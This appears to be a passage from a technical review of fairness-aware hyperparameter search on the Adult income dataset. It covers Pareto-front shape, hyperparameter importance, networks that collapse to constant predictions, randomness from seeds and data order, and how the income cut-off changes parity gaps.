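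These results are compatible with the tie at 0.1. Most settings produce a gap well above 0.05 or a model that has learned little, so few random draws are both accurate and within the stricter limit. A search that uses the results of failed trials has more to gain there. At 0.1, more configurations are acceptable, and random search finds some of them quickly. The choice of search therefore seems to matter more when the limit is strict and trials are few. This explanation is an inference, because the two sets of experiments also differ in model type and number of trials.

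Perrone and colleagues also tested several limits at once on random forests. They first required the difference in false positive rates to stay below 0.05, then added the same limit on the difference in true positive rates, and finally one on the parity gap. FairBO found forests that met all three limits with relatively little loss of accuracy.

### Is the front concave?

In 2021, Schmucker and colleagues attributed the poor performance of weighted sums on Adult to the concave shape of the front, which bulges away from the point of zero error and zero gap. Small networks with a fixed threshold can have such a front, but the published errors fit this description poorly.

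A simple check is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the front. Fairlearn's logistic regression can stand in for the accurate end, with an error of 0.148 and a gap of 0.177. The majority-class classifier is at the other end, with an error of 0.237 and no gap. At a gap of 0.1, the line has an error of

0.148 + (0.077 / 0.177) × 0.089 = 0.187.

If the front were concave throughout, the best network with a gap of 0.1 would have an error above 0.187. The searches found networks with errors of 0.164 to 0.167, well below that limit, so the front is not concave throughout. This conclusion does not depend much on using logistic regression. Even if the most accurate network had an error of 0.14, its gap would have to be below about 0.14 to reverse the conclusion, and accurate models on Adult usually have larger gaps.

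The front as a whole therefore cannot be concave in ordinary units of error and gap, though parts of it may be. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that Schmucker and colleagues rescaled their scores to quantiles. This preserves which models dominate which, but it can change the shape of the front. Here are three invented models, with the share of all trained networks that beat each one:

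| Model | Error | Gap | Share with lower error | Share with smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Compromise | 0.165 | 0.070 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Majority class | 0.239 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

In ordinary units, the straight line between the first and last models has an error of 0.202 at a gap of 0.070. The compromise has an error of 0.165 there, below the line, so the front is convex. In quantiles, the compromise's gap is halfway between the other two, where the line has an error of 0.45. The compromise has an error of 0.60, above the line, so the front is concave. The shape changes because many networks have errors between 0.150 and 0.165, and quantiles stretch that range. If Schmucker and colleagues judged the shape from rescaled scores, this could explain their description.

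Another possible explanation is that each search tries a limited number of networks. Even if the best networks at every gap formed a smooth convex curve, a search would find only some of them. The measured front would have a dent wherever the search found good networks at two gaps but only mediocre ones in between, and chance errors in the validation scores would add more dents. These effects could produce small concave stretches, but they would not make the whole front concave.

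Concavity also doesn't explain the ranking of the searches. If it were the main problem, ParEGO should have done better than random weights, because its formula can select models in a concave part of the front, but it did worse. A search based on ParEGO also came last in the rerun by Awad and colleagues. The poor results of these methods probably have another cause, such as successive halving favouring networks with tiny parity gaps when it ranks them by weighted scores.

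To settle the question, someone could publish the unscaled error and gap of every network, identify the models that no weighted sum can select, and measure those models again on new data. The answer would matter little to a user who limits the gap to 0.1, because random weights found networks as accurate under that limit as the other methods did.

### Results from 2026

*FairRF*, the most detailed recent search on Adult, tunes random forests. *FairRF* evolves a population of 50 configurations over 25 generations, using accuracy and the parity gap as its two objectives. Each configuration contains five settings for the forest and a percentage of training records in which the program flips the sensitive attribute, for example by recording a woman as a man. The method therefore changes the data as well as the hyperparameters. The paper reports averages over 20 repetitions on the 45,222 people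 without missing values:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| *FairRF*, averaged over its front | 0.856 | 0.164 |
| Random draws from the same settings | 0.842 | 0.180 |
| Random forest tuned by grid search | 0.841 | 0.191 |
| Logistic regression tuned by grid search | 0.846 | 0.188 |
| Support vector machine tuned by grid search | 0.835 | 0.185 |

For race, *FairRF* had an accuracy of 0.855 and a gap of 0.073, while the grid-searched forest had 0.841 and 0.102.

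Surprisingly, *FairRF* was better than the ordinary forest on both scores. An average over a front includes models with lower accuracy and a smaller gap, so it should normally be less accurate than a forest tuned for accuracy over the same settings. Flipping some people's recorded sex is unlikely to add 1.5 points of accuracy, so part of the advantage may come from a weak grid search. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search scored configurations on the validation set or the test set. If it used the test set, the reported results are too favourable.

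These figures are hard to compare with those for small networks. *FairRF* has a lower error, 0.144 compared with 0.166, but its average gap is well above 0.1. We also can't tell from the average how accurate its forests are at any particular gap.

*FairRF* also applied the same evolutionary search to four other types of model and compared their hypervolumes. On Adult, with fairness measured between men and women, logistic regression scored 0.245, support vector machines 0.244, single decision trees 0.232, random forests 0.230 and nearest-neighbour models 0.178. The standard deviations are between 0.010 and 0.018, so the first four are close. Random forests did best in most of the paper's tests, but here logistic regression, the simplest model, did at least as well.

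A new method by Sakata and Fukuchi trains features to suit later threshold adjustment, which avoids choosing a trade-off during training. They used a seven-layer perceptron on top of TARTE, a large pretrained model for tables. They conclude that the method consistently beat plain threshold adjustment across their five runs on Adult. However, the mean and quartiles they report imply that it did better by at least 0.020 in four runs and worse by at least 0.027 in the fifth.

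The difference in computing time is clearer. Sakata and Fukuchi trained the model for plain threshold adjustment on Adult in 75 seconds and found the thresholds for ten different limits in another 0.016 seconds. EPO, which trains a separate model for each trade-off, took 115 seconds per model, or about 19 minutes for ten. Threshold adjustment also had a higher average hypervolume than EPO. A hyperparameter search also trains many models, so threshold adjustment is probably worth trying first for anyone allowed to use sex to set thresholds.

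*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) describes another approach. It connects people in a table by links that represent fairness conditions, then shifts the data or predictions closer to satisfying those conditions. The links can express parity between groups, similar treatment of similar people, or both. The method can change the data before training, the model during training or the predictions afterwards, and a grid search over its settings produces a Pareto front.

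Pérez-Peralta and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, which they define as the average of each group's accuracy, because it gives small and large groups equal weight. On Adult, balanced accuracy would be higher than ordinary accuracy, because women count for half of the average and their incomes are easier to predict. The majority-class classifier's score would rise from 76.1 to 79.4 per cent and that of Fairlearn's logistic regression from 85.2 to about 87, so the regression's lead would shrink from nine points to less than eight.

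## Experiments: why changing hyperparameters changes the gap

Hyperparameter searches find networks with a much smaller parity gap than an ordinary model's. Perrone and colleagues think that some settings stop a model from relying on people's sex. Those settings may instead make the model learn less, so that it predicts high income for fewer people of either sex.

### Which settings matter most

Perrone and colleagues trained random forests, boosted trees, small neural networks and linear models on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data sets. For each pairing of algorithm and data set, they tried 100 random hyperparameter configurations with each of ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 results. They then used fANOVA (functional analysis of variance) to estimate how much of the variation in the gap comes from each hyperparameter.

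Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, showed how to do this without training a model for every combination of settings:

1. Fit a random forest that predicts the score, here the gap, from the hyperparameters.
2. For each value of one hyperparameter, average the predictions over all values of the others.
3. Divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the predictions.

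The result is the hyperparameter's share of the variance. Here are invented gaps, in percentage points, for two hyperparameters with two values each:

| | Weak penalty on weights | Strong penalty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| High learning rate | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| Average | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The four gaps have a variance of 54. The average gap at each learning rate is 7 points from the overall average of 8, so the learning rate accounts for a variance of 49, or 91 per cent of the total. The penalty accounts for a variance of 4, or 7 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent comes from the interaction between the two, because the penalty lowers the gap more when the learning rate is high.

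In the real experiments, the most important settings were mostly regularisation settings, which limit how closely a model can fit its training data. For random forests, the most important setting was the maximum tree depth, and for linear models it was the strength of the penalty on the weights. For boosted trees, it was either a penalty or the number of boosting rounds, depending on the data set. For neural networks, it was the initial learning rate. The results were similar for differences in equal opportunity.

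The learning rate can act as a regularisation setting when the length of training is fixed, although it is not usually called one. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The training set has 34,189 people, so with batches of 200, the default in the software that Perrone and colleagues used, 200 epochs contain about 34,200 steps. At the lowest learning rate in their search, 0.000001, a weight can therefore move by only about 0.03 in total, and the network hardly changes from its random starting point. A quarter of the random draws had learning rates below 0.00001, so the 1,000 results probably include many networks that had learned very little.

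Each hyperparameter's share depends on which configurations the researcher includes. *SigOpt Mulch* (2023), which used fANOVA to choose settings for boosted trees, warns that importance scores depend on the search space, task and metric. If the search had covered only learning rates that train a network properly, the learning rate might have had a much smaller share.

fANOVA also averages over good and bad values of all the other settings. A local measure instead starts from one good configuration and varies a single setting. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) compared the two approaches on neural networks for tabular data, looking at performance and not fairness. The local measure ranked the learning rate first overall, but fANOVA did not. A setting's importance across a whole search space can thus differ from its importance to someone adjusting a good network.

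### Freezing the most influential setting

Perrone and colleagues tested their ranking of hyperparameters on Adult by fixing each algorithm's most important hyperparameter and drawing 100 random configurations of the rest. Fewer of the resulting models had a small gap than when every hyperparameter varied. This supports the ranking, since fixing an unimportant hyperparameter should have made little difference.

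But the test can't show why the setting matters, because fixing the learning rate at a value that trains networks well would have removed both the networks that rely less on sex and the networks that had learned nothing. Fixing it at 0.000001 would probably have produced many small gaps and no useful models.

### The argument from a linear model

Perrone and colleagues conjecture that regularisation prevents overfitting, and that this makes a model less able to distinguish between men and women. They support this with a short proof for a linear model. The model gives each person a score w·x, a weighted sum of their features, and predicts high income if the score is at least zero. One feature is sex, coded 0 for women and 1 for men, with weight wₛ.

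Suppose that the other features are distributed identically among men and women. Changing a woman's recorded sex to male, and nothing else, adds wₛ to her score. The men's scores therefore have the same distribution as the women's, shifted by wₛ. If wₛ is positive, the model selects a man whenever a woman with the same other features would score at least −wₛ. The two selection rates then differ only by the people in between:

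gap ≤ P(−wₛ ≤ w·x < 0 | woman).

For example, suppose that women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the model selects 9.1 per cent of women. If wₛ is 1, it selects 25.2 per cent of men, a gap of 16.1 points. If wₛ is 0.5, it selects 15.9 per cent of men, and the gap falls to 6.7 points. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates also improves, from 0.36 to 0.57.

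The bound is correct if its assumption is made slightly stronger. The stated assumption is that sex is uncorrelated with the other features, but the proof requires sex to be independent of them.

The proof also doesn't show that regularisation narrows the gap. If a penalty halves every weight and the model's constant term, every score halves but keeps its sign, so no prediction changes. In this argument, regularisation narrows the gap only if it shrinks the weight on sex by a larger proportion than the rest of the score, which the proof doesn't establish.

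The assumption fails on Adult, where role in the household, occupation and hours all differ between men and women. The Fairlearn logistic regression has no sex column, so wₛ is effectively zero. The bound implies a gap of zero, but the actual gap is 17.7 points. Perrone and colleagues suggest that the weights on features correlated with sex work in the same way, but they don't prove this. Overfitting is also unlikely to cause most of the gap on Adult, because even a perfect predictor would have a gap of 19.5 points.

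They add that more regularisation makes a model's predictions depend less on the data, which moves the gap towards zero. At the extreme, all the feature weights are zero and everyone gets the same prediction. This is true for any model. The gap is small because such a model ignores everything about people, including their sex.

### Predicting high income for fewer people

A network that learns little from the features tends to give everyone a probability close to the overall base rate, which is 23.9 per cent on Adult. Only people with unusually strong signs of a high income then get a probability above the threshold of 0.5. As training gets weaker or the penalty gets heavier, both selection rates fall towards zero, and so does the difference between them.

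Suppose a well-trained model selects 25 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, and a weakly trained one selects 12.5 and 4 per cent. The gap halves from 17 points to 8.5, so the second model meets a limit of 0.1 (10 points). But under both models, a woman's chance of selection is 0.32 times a man's.

The ratio can even get worse. With the invented scores from the section on definitions, weak training might shrink every person's log-odds towards −1.16, the log-odds of the base rate, leaving 58 per cent of the original distance. The network would then select only people to whom the well-trained model gave a probability above about 0.7. That is 13.6 per cent of men and 3.4 per cent of women, so the gap would be 10.2 points and the ratio 0.25.

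If the original scores are true probabilities, this adds about 1.8 points of error. The tuned networks with a gap of at most 0.1 also had an error about 1.8 points higher than the Fairlearn model's. Using a separate threshold for each sex to reach a gap of 10 points would add only a few tenths of a point. The scores are invented, so the close match may be a coincidence, but the published errors are about what we would expect if tuning mostly made networks select fewer people.

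The random forests of Perrone and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In the run they plotted, the only forests that random search found with a gap within the limit of 0.05 were no more accurate than a constant prediction. The fANOVA results also come from random configurations, so some of the small gaps in that analysis probably belong to forests that predict a high income for almost no one. Tree depth would then seem important because very shallow trees can have a majority of low earners in every leaf, and so predict a low income for everyone.

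On COMPAS, however, the same paper reports one random forest with an accuracy of 0.69 and a gap of 0.13, and another with an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.04. The second gap is about 70 per cent smaller, but accuracy is only two points lower, which is hard to explain by a complete collapse in selection rates. A moderate fall in both groups' selection rates could still account for part of the smaller gap.

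### Perceptrons that collapse

In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) observed the collapse itself. They searched over the designs of three kinds of neural network: multilayer perceptrons, ResNets (networks with shortcuts that skip layers) and FT-Transformers (transformers adapted to tables). The perceptrons had 875 possible arrangements of layers and widths, and the search also varied the learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

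They first sampled 100 configurations of each kind of network, trained them for ten epochs and averaged the results over six seeds. They did this on Adult, COMPAS and newer US census data from Pennsylvania. For every kind of network and data set, the standard deviation across configurations was more than 0.051 for the parity gap and more than 0.023 for accuracy. Some choices changed the gap by as much as 0.40.

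They take this spread as evidence that some designs are inherently fairer. But many of the perceptrons were only as accurate as a constant prediction, and collapsed networks, which predict the same class for everyone, can produce such a spread by themselves. If one perceptron in ten predicted low income for everyone and the other nine performed exactly like the Fairlearn logistic regression, the standard deviations would be 0.053 for the gap and 0.027 for accuracy, even though no network would be both useful and fairer than the rest.

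Averaging over seeds can also hide a collapse. If a configuration collapses with three seeds and trains normally with the other three, its average gap is about 0.09 and its average accuracy about 0.81. None of the six networks has those scores, but the average looks like a reasonable compromise on a plot.

Das and Dooley attribute the collapse to the imbalance between high and low earners, and they left perceptrons out of their main experiments. Schmucker and colleagues did find useful perceptrons on Adult, possibly because they trained for up to 200 epochs instead of ten. ResNets and FT-Transformers showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and the gap after only ten epochs, so the case for fairer designs is stronger for them than for perceptrons.

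Das and Dooley had numerical problems when they tried to optimise the ratio of selection rates, which is a further sign that selection rates were low. If a network selects no one, the ratio is zero divided by zero. They attribute the problems to imbalance in the data, which is compatible with this explanation because imbalance makes a network more likely to select almost no one.

### Differences among accurate models

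Collapse can't explain differences between models that are all accurate. Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, looked for such differences in five standard algorithms, none of them a neural network. Their program searched for the fairest and least fair configurations, keeping only those with accuracy at most one point below that of the default settings. They measured the difference in true positive rates and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, but not the parity gap.

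The table shows their results for men and women on Adult. The last column covers only configurations within one point of the best accuracy.

| Algorithm | Accuracy of all configurations kept | Equal-opportunity difference among the most accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.0% to 85.7% | 7.5 to 23.0 |
| Decision tree | 79.2% to 84.9% | 5.5 to 18.1 |
| Logistic regression | 79.6% to 81.1% | 0.1 to 23.0 |
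| Support vector machine | 65.6% to 81.3% | 0.0 to 17.7 |
| Discriminant analysis | 79.1% to 80.2% | 0.0 to 13.7 |

The random forests are the most convincing case. All of them were at least seven points more accurate than the majority-class classifier, yet among forests with nearly the same accuracy, the equal-opportunity difference varied by 15 points. A validation set of this size has about 440 high-earning women, so the standard error of one difference is roughly 2.6 points. Picking the extremes from hundreds of forests exaggerates the range, but chance is unlikely to account for all of it.

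To find out which settings were responsible, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues grouped the configurations by accuracy and fairness, then fitted a small decision tree to predict each configuration's group from its hyperparameters. They repeated this for ten runs of each of three search strategies on six prediction tasks, which gave 180 trees per algorithm. For random forests, the number of features considered at each split appeared in 170 trees, and the minimum leaf size in 160. For support vector machines, no setting appeared in more than 53 trees, which suggests the relevant settings depend on the task.

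These effects fit poorly with the regularisation argument, because requiring larger leaves is a form of regularisation but was associated with more bias. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues explain that a leaf predicts its majority class, and that disadvantaged groups have fewer people in the data, so large leaves favour the advantaged group. On Adult, a forest with large leaves might miss most high-earning women while still finding many high-earning men. The difference would disappear only with much heavier regularisation, when the forest would stop selecting men as well.

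Their accuracy requirement didn't always prevent collapse. On the German credit data, where 70 per cent of people have good credit, the default support vector machine was only 62.8 per cent accurate. The search replaced it with models that were 70.4 per cent accurate and had no measured bias in any run. The improved decision trees had the same scores. Both seem to predict the same class for everyone, and they passed the requirement because the default models were less accurate than always guessing the majority class.

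In a follow-up study, *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a configuration's fairness from its hyperparameters alone. In 40 per cent of cases, the best methods explained at least 95 per cent of the variance. The settings therefore affect fairness systematically, at least on fixed data. However, fairness would also be easy to predict in a region of settings where every model collapses, so this accuracy is compatible with either explanation.

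### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The tables of accuracy and gap in most tuning studies can't show whether a model relies less on sex or just selects fewer people. Three invented models, based on the confusion tables in the section on definitions, show what else to report:

| | Ordinary model | Selects fewer people | Treats the sexes more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 25.0% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
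| Women selected | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| Parity gap (points) | 17.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Ratio | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| High-earning men recognised | 60.5% | 35.0% | 53.5% |
| High-earning women recognised | 52.7% | 31.1% | 70.1% |
| Equal-opportunity difference (points) | 7.8 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.3% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Error | 14.9% | 17.2% | 15.3% |

The selection rates for men and women are the simplest evidence of why the gap changes. If tuning mainly makes a model select fewer people, both rates fall and their ratio stays the same or moves further from 1. If tuning makes the model rely less on sex, the ratio moves closer to 1.

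Das and Dooley define balanced accuracy as the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners that a model classifies correctly. (Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the same name for the average of each group's accuracy.) A model that predicts low income for everyone scores 50 per cent on Das and Dooley's measure, although its ordinary accuracy on Adult is 76 per cent. A fall in balanced accuracy is a much clearer sign of collapse than the small rise in error.

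The equal-opportunity difference is misleading on its own. It is smallest for the model that selects fewer people, because that model misses most high earners of both sexes, and a constant prediction would reduce it to zero. It is largest for the model with more similar selection rates, because that model correctly identifies high-earning women more often than high-earning men. A study should report the true positive rates for women and men separately. The similar fANOVA results for parity and equal opportunity also don't favour the regularisation argument, because a collapse towards constant predictions would shrink both differences.

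*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) studied training that adds noise to protect people's privacy, which also limits what a model can learn from the data. The effect of this training on fairness depended on the measure, which is another reason not to rely on only one. Tuning hyperparameters for performance improved performance in every case but did not reliably improve fairness.

Researchers could also repeat the importance analysis on both objectives. *Leveraging AutoML for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2026) applies fANOVA separately to a network's loss and its carbon emissions. *Hyperparameter Importance Analysis for Multi-Objective AutoML* (Theodorakopoulos, Stahl and Lindauer, 2024) applies fANOVA to weighted sums of two objectives, including accuracy and demographic parity on Adult in one test. If weak training causes the small gaps, the learning rate should be important for both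 error and the gap. However, a setting that lowers error and raises the gap by similar amounts may appear unimportant in an equally weighted sum.

The most direct test would be to adjust each trained network's threshold until it selects the same share of people overall, say 20 per cent, and then measure the gap again. If the differences between configurations mostly disappeared, tuning would mainly have changed how many people the networks select. Any differences that remained would show that the settings had changed how the networks rank men and women. This test needs no retraining, only the networks' scores on the validation set.

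## Repeated and altered experiments: seeds, data splits and the income threshold

The searches on Adult found small networks with a parity gap of at most 0.1 and an error of about 0.166. Repeating a search would give slightly different numbers, because the choice of people for the validation set, the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. The numbers also depend on researchers' decisions, above all the choice to count incomes over 50,000 dollars as high. On Adult, randomness typically changes the gap by about a percentage point, while moving the income threshold can roughly double the gap.

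### Why the selected network tends to break the limit

A search with a limit on the gap keeps the most accurate network whose measured gap is within the limit. Accurate networks on Adult tend to have larger gaps, so networks whose true gap is just over the limit are usually a little more accurate than those just under it. If one of the networks over the limit appears to meet it by chance, the search selects that network over those that really do. This becomes more likely as the search tries more networks.

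Suppose the limit is 10 points and there are five kinds of network, as in the table below. Each measured gap varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is about right for a validation set of 14,650 people. The last two columns give the chance that the search selects each kind if it tries one network of each kind and if it tries ten of each.

| True gap (points) | Error | Chance of appearing to meet the limit | Selected, 5 networks | Selected, 50 networks |
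|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 | 16.6% | 5% | 5% | 39% |
| 10.5 | 16.7% | 20% | 19% | 55% |
| 10.0 | 16.8% | 50% | 38% | 6% |
| 9.5 | 16.9% | 80% | 30% | under 1% |
| 9.0 | 17.0% | 95% | 7% | under 1% |

The selected network's true gap exceeds the limit 24 per cent of the time when there are five networks to choose from, and 94 per cent of the time when there are fifty. With fifty, the true gap averages 10.7 points, although the measured gap is never above 10.

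The example exaggerates the effect because it treats the chance deviations as independent. A real search evaluates every network on the same people, and the networks' predictions match for most of them, so the measured gaps tend to be too high or too low together.

One remedy is to search with a stricter limit than the real one. If the search in the example accepted only measured gaps of 9 points or less, the chance of selecting a network with a true gap above 10 points would fall from 94 to about 6 per cent, and the average error would rise by about 0.2 points. Another remedy is to measure the selected network on a test set, which removes the bias from the reported gap but doesn't make the network fairer.

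*FairRF* may have used its test set during its search, and Schmucker and colleagues had no test set for their searches over small networks. The networks they reported as having a gap of at most 0.1 therefore probably exceed that limit slightly on average. The excess is unlikely to be much more than a percentage point, so it cannot explain why their gaps are so much smaller than the 17.7 points of an ordinary logistic regression. It could affect comparisons between search methods, since a method that tries more networks is more likely to find one that scores well by chance.

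### Training the same network again

Retraining a network with the same settings on the same people also changes its gap. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, using a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Their data covered 195,665 people in California and came from ACSIncome, a newer census task that also involves predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Their main measure was average odds, the mean of the differences between men and women in true positive rates and in false positive rates. Over 50 runs, this measure varied far more than the network's overall performance.

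They then separated two sources of chance. In one set of runs they changed the starting weights but kept the order of the training examples, and in another they changed the order but kept the weights. They recorded average odds after every epoch from 100 to 300. Runs with the same order had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights. The correlations for demographic parity, measured as one minus the ratio of selection rates, were almost the same (0.96 and 0.03).

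The examples a network saw most recently in training affect its average odds the most. When Ganesh and colleagues took networks with different training histories and trained them all for one more epoch with the data in the same order, the networks ended up with nearly the same average odds. High-earning women, the smallest of the four groups by sex and income, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their prediction change between epochs. Longer training didn't stabilize average odds, which were still fluctuating after 3,000 epochs.

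Ganesh and colleagues exploited this effect by arranging one epoch so that its last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This made the network about as fair as standard fairness methods did, with little loss of performance. An order with three low-earning women for every high-earning one made it less fair than ordinary training did.

In a hyperparameter search, some configurations therefore look fair because their last epoch happened to have a favourable data order. Ganesh and colleagues found that, with all settings unchanged, the best fairness score kept improving as they looked at more saved versions of a network, whether from new runs or from later epochs of one run.

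Unlike a lucky validation set, a favourable data order can produce a network whose gap is also smaller on new people. A lender who deploys that exact network benefits, but one who retrains next year with the same hyperparameters may get a different gap, because the hyperparameters alone do not determine it.

Results on Adult itself seem to vary only modestly with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), ordinary training gave an average gap between men and women of 0.24 (standard deviation 0.01) over several seeds, and an average equal-opportunity difference of 0.39 (standard deviation 0.03). The equal-opportunity difference varies more, probably because it depends on the few high-earning women.

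Removing information about sex from the model's inner features reduced the gap to 0.01 but lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.78. One point of variation between seeds is negligible beside a 23-point difference between methods, but it matters more in a search that accepts a network with a gap of 0.095 and rejects one with a gap of 0.105. The decision threshold also had a much larger effect than the seed. Lowering it from 0.5 to about 0.22 gave the ordinary model a gap of 0.40.

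### Training on different people

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how much a prediction about one person depends on who else was in the training data. They split the data into training and test sets, drew 101 random samples with replacement from the training set, and trained a model on each. They repeated this for ten splits.

For each person in the test set, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If B₀ of the B models predict low income and B₁ predict high income, it is

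1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The result is 1 if all 101 models agree and 0.495 if they split 51 to 50, in which case a person's prediction is close to a coin toss.

With random forests, most people in Adult had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women. This is unsurprising, since few women have incomes near or above 50,000 dollars, so a model can safely predict low income for most of them.

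Cooper and colleagues then combined the 101 models' predictions by vote. They made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75, so a person received a prediction only if at least 87 models agreed. The table shows the results for Adult. The gap after voting covers only people who received a prediction.

| Model | Women selected | Men selected | Gap (points) | Gap after voting | Women without a prediction | Men without a prediction |
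|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.2% | 26.5% | 18.3 | 17.8 | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Decision tree | 12.1% | 32.4% | 20.3 | 18.2 | 18.2% | 37.7% |
| Random forest | 9.8% | 29.8% | 20.0 | 17.1 | 11.2% | 28.4% |

The demographic parity gap on Adult therefore persists across training samples. It was between 18 and 21 percentage points for three kinds of model, and it hardly shrank even when the forests made no prediction for more than a quarter of the men. Across splits, the standard deviation of the logistic regression's selection rate was only 0.3 points for women and 0.5 for men.

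Cooper and colleagues found that most of the data sets commonly used in fairness research are close to fair after allowing for arbitrary predictions, and they name Adult as one of two exceptions. This conclusion rests on differences in error rates, which they calculate in an unusual way. In their tables, a group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its overall error rate, so each must be a share of the whole group, whereas the usual definitions divide by the number of people with the relevant true label.

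The choice of definition makes a large difference on COMPAS. The reported false positive rates for logistic regression are 14.7 per cent for non-white defendants and 12.6 per cent for white ones, a difference of 2.1 points. Under the usual definition, the same results give about 29 and 21 per cent, a difference of 8 points. The conclusion also doesn't extend to demographic parity, since voting increased the logistic regression's parity gap on COMPAS from 14.5 to 18.7 points.

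### Choices made before training

Researchers also prepare Adult in different ways before training. Some drop the rows with missing values, and some remove the sex column. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that papers often don't document such choices, even though the choices affect the measured fairness.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, proposed a way to measure this influence, which they call multiverse analysis. A researcher lists the reasonable options for every decision, runs the whole experiment for each combination, and reports the full range of results. Their example predicts who has public health insurance, and compares racial groups by equalised odds. It has nine decisions:

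- which sensitive attributes to remove from the features
- whether to drop the smallest racial groups
- whether to rescale the numbers
- how to group ages
- how to group incomes
- how to encode categories
- which type of model to train
- how to balance the split between training and test data
- whether to select everyone with a score above 0.5, the top tenth or the top quarter

These decisions have two to five options each, which gives 61,440 combinations. A second analysis keeps the model fixed and evaluates it in 28 ways. For example, an evaluator can compare each racial group separately or combine all minorities into one group, and can use the whole test set or only people from Los Angeles.

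Simson and colleagues found that the same model can get very different fairness scores depending on how someone evaluates it. A company could therefore try several evaluations and publish only the most flattering result. They call this fairness hacking. It is harder to detect than switching to a different fairness measure, because the name of the measure stays the same.

They also explain why the records of a hyperparameter search are a poor substitute for a multiverse analysis. Methods such as Bayesian optimisation concentrate their trials on settings that look promising, so they sample the options unevenly. Random search doesn't have this problem, so a researcher can use its trials both to find a good network and to study the effect of each setting.

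These results don't show how much preprocessing matters on Adult. Simson and colleagues chose a different task, partly because they consider Adult's income cut-off arbitrary.

### Moving the income line

Ding and colleagues point out that the median income in the United States in 1994 was 26,000 dollars. An income of 50,000 dollars was at the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so the great majority of women and Black people in Adult are in the low-income class. A standard logistic regression correctly classifies 85 per cent of people overall, 91.4 per cent of Black people and 92.7 per cent of women. Ding and colleagues call this untypical, since models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The high accuracy for both groups partly reflects the 50,000-dollar threshold. Predicting low income for every Black person, for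 example, would already be right about 88 per cent of the time.

The original file records only whether an income is above 50,000 dollars, but Ding and colleagues' reconstruction contains the income itself. They could therefore move the line. For each cut-off from 6,000 to 70,000 dollars, they trained gradient-boosted trees on 32,094 people and tested them on 13,755. They then applied three methods for achieving demographic parity between men and women:

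- LFR, the prototype method by Zemel and colleagues
- a method by Agarwal and colleagues that adds the parity condition to training
- separate adjustments to the finished model's decisions for men and women

Both accuracy and the parity gap changed substantially with the income cut-off. Reaching parity reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off near 25,000 dollars than at one near 50,000. The relation between fairness measures also changed, and with the method that acts during training, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs there were so few high earners that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity were too wide to compare the methods usefully.

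The experiment puts LFR at a disadvantage to the other two methods because Ding and colleagues chose its settings by a grid search at 50,000 dollars and kept them for every other cut-off. Some of its weakness at those other cut-offs may therefore come from poor tuning. This does not affect the general result, which held for all three methods.

### Why parity is more expensive near the median

A rough calculation explains much of this. It assumes that the logarithms of men's and women's incomes follow bell curves of the same width, chosen to match Adult's base rates at $50,000 and an overall median of $26,000. The last column of the table gives the lowest error at parity for a predictor that knows every true label, which is the difference in base rates times the women's share of the data.

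| Income line | Men above it | Women above it | Difference (points) | Ratio | Least error at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 91% | 73% | 17.9 | 0.80 | 5.9% |
| 25,000 dollars | 61% | 33% | 28.0 | 0.54 | 9.3% |
| 50,000 dollars | 30% | 11% | 19.5 | 0.36 | 6.5% |
| 70,000 dollars | 18% | 5% | 13.2 | 0.29 | 4.4% |

The difference is largest near the middle and shrinks towards both ends, because nearly everyone is on the same side of a very low or very high line. The ratio falls as the line rises, so women's relative disadvantage is greater at 70,000 dollars than at 25,000, although the difference is less than half as large.

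*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern with a different model, XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees. The paper studies anonymisation, the blurring of personal details so that nobody can identify an individual. One experiment moved the income threshold through the rebuilt Adult data in steps of ten percentiles, averaging over 40 runs. Differences between men and women were largest in the middle of the range, with or without anonymisation. At the median, the parity gap was 0.38 on the original data.

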